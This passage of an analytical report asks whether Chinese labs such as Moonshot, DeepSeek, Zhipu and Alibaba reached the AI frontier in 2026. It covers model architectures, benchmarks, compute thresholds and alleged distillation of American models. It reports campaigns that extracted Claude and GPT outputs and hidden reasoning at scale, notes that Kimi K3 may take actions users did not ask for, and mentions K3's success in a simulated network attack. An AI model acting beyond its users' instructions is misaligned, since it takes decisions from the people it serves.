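Lin and Yao disagree less than it seems, because Lin was talking about overtaking the leading labs and Yao about catching up with them. Speakers at the summit also said that US computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's, and that this forced Chinese companies to focus on current projects.

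Tang's reason, according to an unsigned podcast summary by Stellar Moments, was that Chinese labs publish open models and flattering test results, while the strongest American systems stay closed. Tang, who competes with those systems, was describing the same problem of unreleased models.

These statements are informed judgements made before most of China's 2026 models appeared. They carry some weight because Tang had a motive to sound optimistic, as Zhipu and MiniMax had just raised more than $1 billion between them on the Hong Kong stock market. But executives who complain about a lack of chips have an interest in getting more of them.

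### Catching up at what?

In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that when Americans say China is catching up, they confuse the contest to build the most capable models with the contests over inputs (talent, electricity and data) and adoption by companies and consumers. The Next Web's article on the 2.7 per cent, for example, lists China's share of AI patents and its robot installations alongside the model gap.

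Qian accepts that China has some of these advantages but denies that they bring it much closer to the frontier. She argues that a few famous returnees, such as Yao and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, do not amount to an exodus. She reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs paid roughly an eighth of American salaries. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. That is compatible with Qian's retention figure, because most researchers already there may stay even as fewer arrive.

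China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power also helps a lab only if it has chips to run, and Qian regards chips and memory as the real constraint.

China's supposed advantage in data looks weak to Qian for two reasons. Labs in both countries pre-train on largely the same internet, where Chinese makes up about 1.1 per cent of the content, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat withhold much of their text. Progress also depends increasingly on post-training, which needs specialised data, and she thinks China's industry for producing such data is still at an early stage. She cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55 per cent by late 2026.

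Her case is strongest for the near future. Electricity supply and the training of scientists change slowly, so they are weak evidence of who will have the better model next year, but they could matter a good deal over a decade. She also goes too far in concluding from Epoch AI's index that China is nowhere close to catching up. When Kimi K3 was released, it matched a five-month-old American model on that index, which many people would call close.

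### Why the size of the lead matters

The figures have become part of a debate about whether American labs can slow down without being overtaken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that US companies can slow their work only as far as the American lead allows, because if they slow any further, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible.

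His question can be answered, at least roughly, with a lag in months but not with a percentage. If American labs stopped entirely and Chinese labs kept advancing at the frontier's old pace, a six-month lead would last six months. If American labs continued at half speed, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, so the six-month lead would last a year. At that speed, a four-month lead would last eight months and an eight-month lead would last 16. These figures would be too low if Chinese labs rely on American models and methods to advance, because an American slowdown would then slow them too.

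Readers who take 2.7 or 3 per cent to mean parity will conclude that there is no room for any slowdown, but they may disagree about export controls. Bloomberg's report treats China's progress as a reason to doubt that the controls work, while people Qian met in Washington wanted stricter ones so that the United States would feel able to slow down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

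## Which Chinese labs qualify in 2026

At least ten of the sixteen organisations building general-purpose models in China at the end of 2023 released large models of their own in 2025 or 2026. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, had joined them. In November 2026, none of these eleven labs had the world's best model, and none was known to have used 10^26 FLOP on a training run. Moonshot and probably Zhipu still passed the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month test. Alibaba and DeepSeek had passed it earlier in the year.

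### Eleven labs and their models

The table lists a recent large model from each lab. The sizes of the Baidu, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Zhipu models come from *CypherTurn* (2026), a paper on database queries that describes each model it compares.

| Lab | Model and date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights | Owners or backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | open | the hedge fund High-Flyer, other investors |
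| Alibaba | Qwen3.8, by September 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | open | listed company |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | open | venture capital, Alibaba, Tencent |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, February 2026 (GLM-5.3 by September) | 744 billion | 40 billion | open | listed company |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0, February 2026 | – | – | closed | private investors, founders and staff |
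| Tencent | Hy4, by November 2026 | – | – | apparently open | listed company |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, April 2026 | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | open | listed company |
| MiniMax | M2.7, March 2026 (M3 by June) | 230 billion | 10 billion | open | listed company |
| StepFun | Step 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | 196 billion | 11 billion | open | venture capital, state funds |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0, January 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 72 billion | closed | listed company |
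| Huawei | openPangu-Ultra-MoE, 2025 | 718 billion | 39 billion | open | its employees |

All the models with published sizes are mixtures of experts. Most are open-weight, including the newest from Moonshot and Zhipu, which had kept their best models private in 2023 and early 2024. Baidu still sold access to ERNIE 5.0, but it published the weights of a cheaper model in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

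The start-ups now get their money from different sources. Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, while StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) from private and state investors the same month. DeepSeek relied on its parent company's profits for its first years, but it has since raised billions in funding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

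### Why Baichuan and 01.AI stopped

01.AI was the first to stop competing at the frontier. In January 2025 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company would stop training very large models, and much of its pre-training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business. He argued that only the biggest companies could afford to keep scaling up, and that start-ups should build small, cheap models and sell applications. DeepSeek released R1 a few weeks later, and by March 01.AI was selling business software that ran on DeepSeek's models.

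Baichuan now focuses on medicine. It cut its finance business in 2025, several co-founders left, and Wang Xiaochuan put the remaining effort into an AI doctor. The company still publishes models but no longer trains the large ones from scratch. It made Baichuan-M2 (August 2025) by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and Baichuan-M3 (January 2026) from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Shanghai AI Laboratory also built its scientific model Intern-S1 by further training another developer's model.

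Competing had become much more expensive. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 15 times as much training compute as 01.AI had used for Yi-34B in 2023. The price war of May 2024 had cut what a lab could charge for access, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were giving away base models that a small company could hardly improve on. A shortage of chips may also have contributed, since the stock that Lee described in late 2023 would have lasted only until about the spring of 2025. But chips don't explain everything, because Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax faced the same export rules and carried on.

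### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as its predecessor, K2 (*Kimi K2*, 2025), and uses more than three times as many for each token. Moonshot claims in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the new design and training recipe are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, which would mean reaching the same quality with roughly 40 per cent of the compute. Nobody outside the company has checked that figure.

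#### Attention over a million tokens

K3 can process up to 1,048,576 tokens at once. At that length, ordinary attention needs about 5.5 × 10^11 comparisons between tokens in every layer, and doubling the length quadruples that number. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examines the configuration file Moonshot released and counts 93 layers in K3, only 24 of which make all these comparisons. Those 24 layers use a version of the latent attention that DeepSeek introduced with V2.

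The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a method Moonshot had published in 2025. Such a layer keeps no list of earlier tokens. It has a table of fixed size, S, and updates it as each token t arrives:

S(t) = (I − β k kᵀ) · D · S(t−1) + β k vᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix. D holds numbers between 0 and 1 that make old entries fade, and β controls how strongly the layer writes. The part in brackets erases what the table held under the key k, and the last term then writes the new value there. The work per token stays the same however long the text is. But a fixed-size table can't store a million tokens exactly, so Moonshot kept a full attention layer after every three of these layers.

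The chip processes tokens in tiles of 16 and has to divide by the accumulated fading, which can produce numbers too large for a 16-bit format. K3 therefore limits how fast entries can fade by keeping the natural logarithm of the fading factor at or above −5 per token. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's 47-page technical report, explains that the logarithm then stays at or above −80 over 16 tokens. The reciprocal is at most e^80, or about 5.5 × 10^34, which a common 16-bit format can represent. Moonshot's earlier model had no such limit, so part of its calculation could not use the fastest units on the chip.

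#### Layers and experts

K3 also changes how layers pass on their results. A conventional network adds each layer's output to a running total, in which the contributions of early layers gradually get lost. In K3, a layer sets its own weights for combining earlier outputs. Doing this for every pair of layers would take too many computing resources, so Moonshot grouped them into seven blocks of 12 layers and one of nine, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A layer can use the results of those blocks as well as the original token.

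Nearly all of the parameters sit in the experts. Each token enters the network as 7,168 numbers, which K3 compresses to 3,584 before passing them to the chosen experts. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts and an inner width of 3,072. If an expert consists of three matrices, as is usual, then it has

3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters,

and 896 experts in each of 92 layers (one layer has no experts) come to 2.72 trillion. This is almost the whole of the published total. The router picks 16 experts per layer, which adds up to 49 billion active parameters. Attention, two shared experts per layer and smaller parts supply the rest of the 104 billion.

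K3 has 896 experts, so some are more likely to stay idle than in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's small, fixed corrections to each expert's bias respond slowly when the load changes, so K3 calculates the bias directly from the distribution of the router's scores. If all experts are equally busy, each handles 16/896 of the tokens, or 1.8 per cent, so the software in effect sets the cut-off score to admit that share.

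For post-training, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three kinds of work (general, agentic and programming) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model on what the nine had learned. The reinforcement learning and the tests together used 51.2 million temporary virtual machines, in which the model could run programs and use tools.

#### What Moonshot claimed

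Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. The table gives six of them, with Elo-type ratings for GDPval-AA and scores out of 100 for the others.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon, long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| FrontierSWE, software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 67.3 |
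| GDPval-AA v2, professional work | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 | 1,514 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |

K3 was far ahead of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model only a month older, on the longer programming tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compares K3 with two leading American models on 35 benchmarks and counts 12 wins over Fable 5 and 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the wins are tiny, such as 34.8 to 34.7 on a spreadsheet test, and three of the benchmarks are Moonshot's own.

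Moonshot used its own agent software to run K3 on most programming tests, which might have raised K3's scores. The choice of software made little difference on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.3 with the software the benchmark's organisers use. Fable 5 was at a disadvantage in some comparisons because the weaker Opus 4.8 answered when Fable 5 refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy.

The choice of tests matters more. Of the 35 tests, 24 cover images or agentic work, and none covers hacking, very long texts or research-level mathematics. scaling01 points out that K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, when Epoch AI tested it separately on FrontierMath. On WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages built by models, K3 beat every closed model within hours of its launch.

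Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), states that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The launch post notes a noticeable gap in user experience and says K3 may make decisions the user didn't ask for when instructions are unclear.

Anyone can download K3, but few can run it, because the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter and Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected processors. Sources disagree about the licence. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes it as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. The more likely account comes from Diogenes / Oratis, who compared the release pages and found that the weights have a separate, more restrictive Kimi K3 licence, while only the accompanying software is under MIT or Apache terms.

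### From third place to seventh

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and factual accuracy into its Intelligence Index. On July 17, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57, behind only Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). No Google, Meta or xAI model scored as high. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 61 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*) and moved K3 to fourth.

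In September Artificial Analysis changed the index, and K3's score dropped to 44. The newsletter The Code keeps a copy of the announcement, so three models can be compared before and after the change.

| Model | July 2026 | September 2026, version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | −13 |

The models had hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop comes from harder tests. K3 kept its place behind the same two rivals but fell to seventh at best because four newer American models scored higher: Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, Opus 5 at 51 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48.

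One of the new tests was a version of AutomationBench, which tests models on office tasks in simulated business software. In July Moonshot had reported that K3 came first on the public tasks, with 30.8 per cent against 29.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis instead uses 657 private tasks. K3 lost one to three points more than its rivals in the September revision, but that difference across a whole index is too small to show that K3 had benefited from public questions.

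Moonshot's next model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further post-training. In the company's own tests, it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2). According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, nobody had independently checked these results. In November 2026, K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65.

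The 18-point gap can't be compared directly with the gaps of three points in July and nine in September, because the scores are not on the same scale. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the index again so that labs could not train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Anthropic had also released a new model, while Moonshot had only retrained an old one. The gap may have widened because Chinese models did relatively worse on hidden questions, as they did in some of CAISI's tests, but a single pair of scores can't separate that from ordinary progress by American labs.

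### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Qwen3.8

Unlike Moonshot, DeepSeek concentrated with V4 on reducing the compute needed to process very long texts, and it kept the number of active parameters to less than half of K3's. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked V4 Pro joint first with MiniMax's M3 among open-weight models, at 44 points. By September, an updated V4 Pro scored 36 on the revised index, behind models from Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba.

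V4 Pro's advantage is its price. On tests of business strategy and operations in July, it cost $0.03 per task and Fable 5 cost $3.48, though Fable 5 scored 12 points higher, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. DeepSeek's best entry was 38th that month in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes. That ranking alone understates DeepSeek's strength, because a company may care more about running costs than about rank.

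Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It led the open-weight models in five of the six industries that Artificial Analysis examined in July. In engineering it came fifth overall, two points behind Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. By September Zhipu had also released GLM-5.3, which tied with K3 at 44 on the revised index, and a smaller Flash version, which scored 42. If GLM-5.3 is still about the size of GLM-5, it matched K3's score with well under half as many active parameters.

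Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is larger than GLM-5.3 and nearly as big as K3, but it scored 40 on the September index, four points below GLM-5.3. The version with published weights is apparently the one Alibaba sells as Qwen3.8 Max. That would be a change of policy, because Alibaba had sold Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max only as online services. Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, was roughly level with GLM-5.2. It scores 153.2 on the ECI, half a point above GLM-5.2 in the same edition of Epoch AI's data.

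### Who has passed 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI has published compute estimates for only some of these models. For others, the rule of six gives an estimate if the developer disclosed the number of training tokens. If the developer didn't disclose it, the number of active parameters is still enough to calculate how many tokens the model would need to reach the European threshold.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Source and confidence | Tokens needed for 10^25 |
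|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, speculative | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, likely | 34 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | rule of six, 28.5 trillion tokens | 42 trillion |
| openPangu-Ultra-MoE | 4.4 × 10^24 | rule of six, about 19 trillion tokens | 43 trillion |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, likely | 52 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | – | no token count found | 16 trillion |
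| Qwen3.8 | – | no token count found | 18 trillion |
| ERNIE 5.0 | – | no token count found | 23 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | – | no token count found | 40 trillion |
| Step 3.5 Flash | – | well below the threshold | 152 trillion |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | – | well below the threshold | 167 trillion |

K3 is almost certainly above the threshold. Its pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if Moonshot used only the 15.5 trillion tokens it used for K2, and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if it used as many as GLM-5 was trained on. Qwen3.8 is very probably above it too, since Alibaba had already trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. ERNIE 5.0 would qualify if Baidu trained it on a typical number of tokens for 2026, but Baidu hasn't disclosed the number, so this is a guess.

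DeepSeek V4 Pro most likely crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although Epoch AI's estimate is 3 per cent short of it. That estimate is exactly what the rule of six (six FLOP per active parameter per token) gives for 33 trillion tokens, so it seems to cover only pre-training, whereas the European rule counts all training. The rest of training can add much more than 3 per cent. Kimi K2's published figures give 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, while Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 for K2 Thinking, which is 40 per cent more. Adding the same 40 per cent to GLM-5 would bring it to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

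No Chinese model is known to have reached 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Californian law. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach it, or a vast amount of reinforcement learning, and Qwen3.8 and ERNIE 5.0 would have needed even more. Epoch AI estimates 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, though it calls this speculative. Its list of the largest models puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a plausible range from half the threshold to twice it. Whether American models meet the legal threshold is therefore often a guess as well.

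Even the number of active parameters is unavailable for ByteDance's Seed 2.0, Tencent's Hy4 and MiniMax's M3. As listed companies, MiniMax and Zhipu have to publish accounts, which Epoch AI has used to compare their total spending on computing with the cost of their final training runs. Accounts can put an upper limit on what a company could have spent in a year, but they don't show how large any one run was.

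### The labs against the criteria

The Forum's twelve-month rule compares a lab's model with the best model that is at least a year old, so the threshold rises as stronger models reach that age. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the threshold on Epoch AI's index was 147.1, set by OpenAI's o3, and V4 Pro passed with 149.2. On August 7, GPT-5 reached twelve months and raised the threshold to about 150, just above V4 Pro's score. Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on November 18. K3 still passes with 157.3. GLM-5.2 falls a point short, but GLM-5.3 probably passes, since it equalled K3 on the other index. Qwen3.7-Max is too close to the threshold to tell whether it passes.

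Several judgements rest on weaker evidence. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 counts as passing because its Arena rating in March 2026 was 59 points above the best American rating of February 2025. MiniMax M3 equalled V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index in June, and a Xiaomi model came just after Kimi K2.6. Tencent's Hy4 came first in a blind test by 213 finance professionals, which is evidence of its ability in financial work but not of its general rank.

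| Lab | Best model in the world | Twelve-month rule at release | Twelve-month rule, late November 2026 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Official recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | no | yes | yes | almost certainly | no | – |
| Zhipu | no | yes | probably | probably not | no | signed in Seoul |
| Alibaba | no | yes | too close to call | yes, probably | no | invited to Bletchley |
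| DeepSeek | no | yes | not with the April V4 Pro | probably, just | no | – |
| ByteDance | no | probably | cannot be judged | cannot be judged | cannot be judged | – |
| MiniMax | no | probably | cannot be judged | M2.7 no, M3 unknown | M2.7 no, M3 unknown | signed after Seoul |
| Xiaomi | no | probably | cannot be judged | probably not | no | – |
| Tencent | no | cannot be judged | cannot be judged | cannot be judged | cannot be judged | invited to Bletchley |
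| Baidu | no | cannot be judged | cannot be judged | possibly | no | – |
| StepFun | no | cannot be judged | cannot be judged | no | no | – |
| Huawei | no | cannot be judged | cannot be judged | no | no | – |

Official recognition is now the most outdated criterion. Moonshot and DeepSeek lack the kind of recognition given to labs in 2023 and 2024, while 01.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments after the summit, no longer trains large models.

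The table has no column for the danger criterion because only a few of these models have had a relevant test published. The evidence is strongest for K3, which succeeded in one attack on a simulated network in the British and American institutes' joint trial, but the network had no active defenders.

#### Are the leaders frontier labs?

The best argument for including Moonshot is that in July 2026 its top model ranked above those of Google, Meta and xAI, which people routinely call frontier labs, on Artificial Analysis' index. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a higher-ranked model. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba also train their own base models, and some of them now invent methods as well as copy them. Moonshot's K3 uses DeepSeek's attention method and improves on DeepSeek's way of balancing experts. It also uses Moonshot's own attention method, which other labs can adopt.

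However, a high rank can last only weeks. K3 had dropped to fourth within two weeks. Nothing suggests that any Chinese lab has trained a model on the scale of Grok 4. scaling01 also argues that K3 did so well partly because American labs were holding back larger models, naming Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both came out in September and beat K3, which supports the argument, but comparing released models with unreleased ones would be unfair to labs that release promptly. Another objection is that Chinese models draw on American ones, which is serious if a lab could not have reached its level alone.

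For most purposes the twelve-month rule is the most sensible of these tests, because a lab can pass it by keeping up, without having to lead. Moonshot is a frontier lab by that rule, and Zhipu very likely is too. Alibaba and DeepSeek belong in the same group, since both qualified during 2026 and either could do so again with its next large model. ByteDance may also belong there, but it publishes too little for outsiders to be sure.

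## How much Chinese progress owes to the outputs of US models

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused most of the leading Chinese labs of training their models on answers from American models. If a lab's best model depends on Claude or GPT, the lab may stay within a year of the frontier only as long as it can keep copying. There is fairly good evidence that several Chinese labs collected American models' answers on a large scale. It is far less certain how much this improved their own models, because nobody has published a measurement.

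### What a stronger model's answers teach

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a more capable teacher. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that researchers are drawn to such methods because they automatically produce large volumes of training data.

The student learns from the teacher's answers much as it learned from web text in pre-training. If the question is x and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers

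loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing everything before it. An answer of 5,000 tokens therefore provides 5,000 small corrections. Together they show the student how to start, which steps to take and when to check its work. A lab that distils its own model can also copy the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose, which carry more information. Outside customers usually see only the text.

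Reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, gives the student one reward for a whole answer, and it works only if the student sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 answers then contains at least one success only

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent

of the time, so about 98 groups in 100 teach the model nothing. A teacher that can already solve such problems may supply a worked solution at the first attempt.

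DeepSeek's paper on R1 compared the two methods on the same base model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The comparison leaves out what DeepSeek had already spent on making R1.

Distillation helps pre-training much less, because pre-training needs far more text. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has reported, involved 151 million exchanges. Even if each had yielded 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 0.76 trillion, or 2 per cent of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. For post-training, though, 151 million exchanges is a very large number, almost 190 times the size of the set of examples used for R1.

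The student model also has to be capable already. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained Llama models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked their answers, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and hardly improved on tests of knowledge.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Moonshot, for example, combined nine of its own teacher models in Kimi K3. Developers may also distil another company's model if its terms allow it. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone train other models on its outputs.

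NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a copy of a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but in July 2026 US officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collection of outputs could amount to intellectual property theft.

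### The accusations

In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 it sent the House of Representatives' China committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", a phrase Mahmood quoted in testimony to the committee. In the memo, OpenAI accepted that distillation had legitimate uses but objected to "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

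Anthropic gave the first detailed figures on February 23. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges mostly concerned programming, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

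The White House made a similar accusation in April. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also claimed that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

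Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gives much larger counts. The daily averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals, on the assumption that "between May and July" means all three months.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Uses described by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | reasoning transcripts for training Qwen; AI research |
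| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | answers for Kimi's customers; reasoning transcripts |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | answers for DeepSeek's customers; reasoning transcripts |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | mostly cleaning up transcripts; grading answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | training data based on its users' sessions |

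The counts add up to about 190 million, but they can't be used to rank the labs because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, yet its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no counts for them.

On September 30, OpenAI then accused people associated with Moonshot of taking part in a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first attempts to the first week of July. The company observed 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and stopped the campaign by July 28. It attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot but did not know whether all the operators belonged together, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to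 copy its AI model capabilities*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution.

This campaign is a poor explanation for Kimi K3, because Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, more than a week before the campaign peaked. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not say how many of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's figures are more relevant, since the company had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February.

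### What the accused have said and disclosed

The Chinese government called on Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations", said many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

Moonshot has given the most specific reply. In July, the Trump administration alleged that the company had built K3 through distillation. Moonshot denied this and credited proprietary innovations (Military Times, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026). It told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's 2026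 memo (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*).

Moonshot's account of K3's design may be true, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A lab can invent an architecture and still use Claude's solutions to programming tasks in post-training.

The labs' technical papers describe architecture in much more detail than data. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had pre-trained V3 on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This would explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. In the Kimi K2 paper, Moonshot said that it used its own earlier model and other in-house models to generate candidate answers for post-training.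 Neither paper has a full list of data sources that an outsider could check, and both predate the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026.

### The Reuters document review

Reuters offers evidence that doesn't depend on the American labs' logs. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and spoke to people familiar with the industry. AsiaOne published the results on November 17 in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

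Some Chinese papers describe distillation openly. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used GPT-4o mini to translate them. They turned these into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents.

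Reuters also found specialist workers preparing the material and companies developing software to automate the process. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

The Reuters review shows that distillation had spread from universities into industry. It can't show how common distillation is, because the published account doesn't explain how Reuters chose the documents, and its search was more likely to find researchers who distil than those who don't. The papers in its examples also cover research projects and smaller models rather than flagships such as K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

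A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Does distillation explain the progress?

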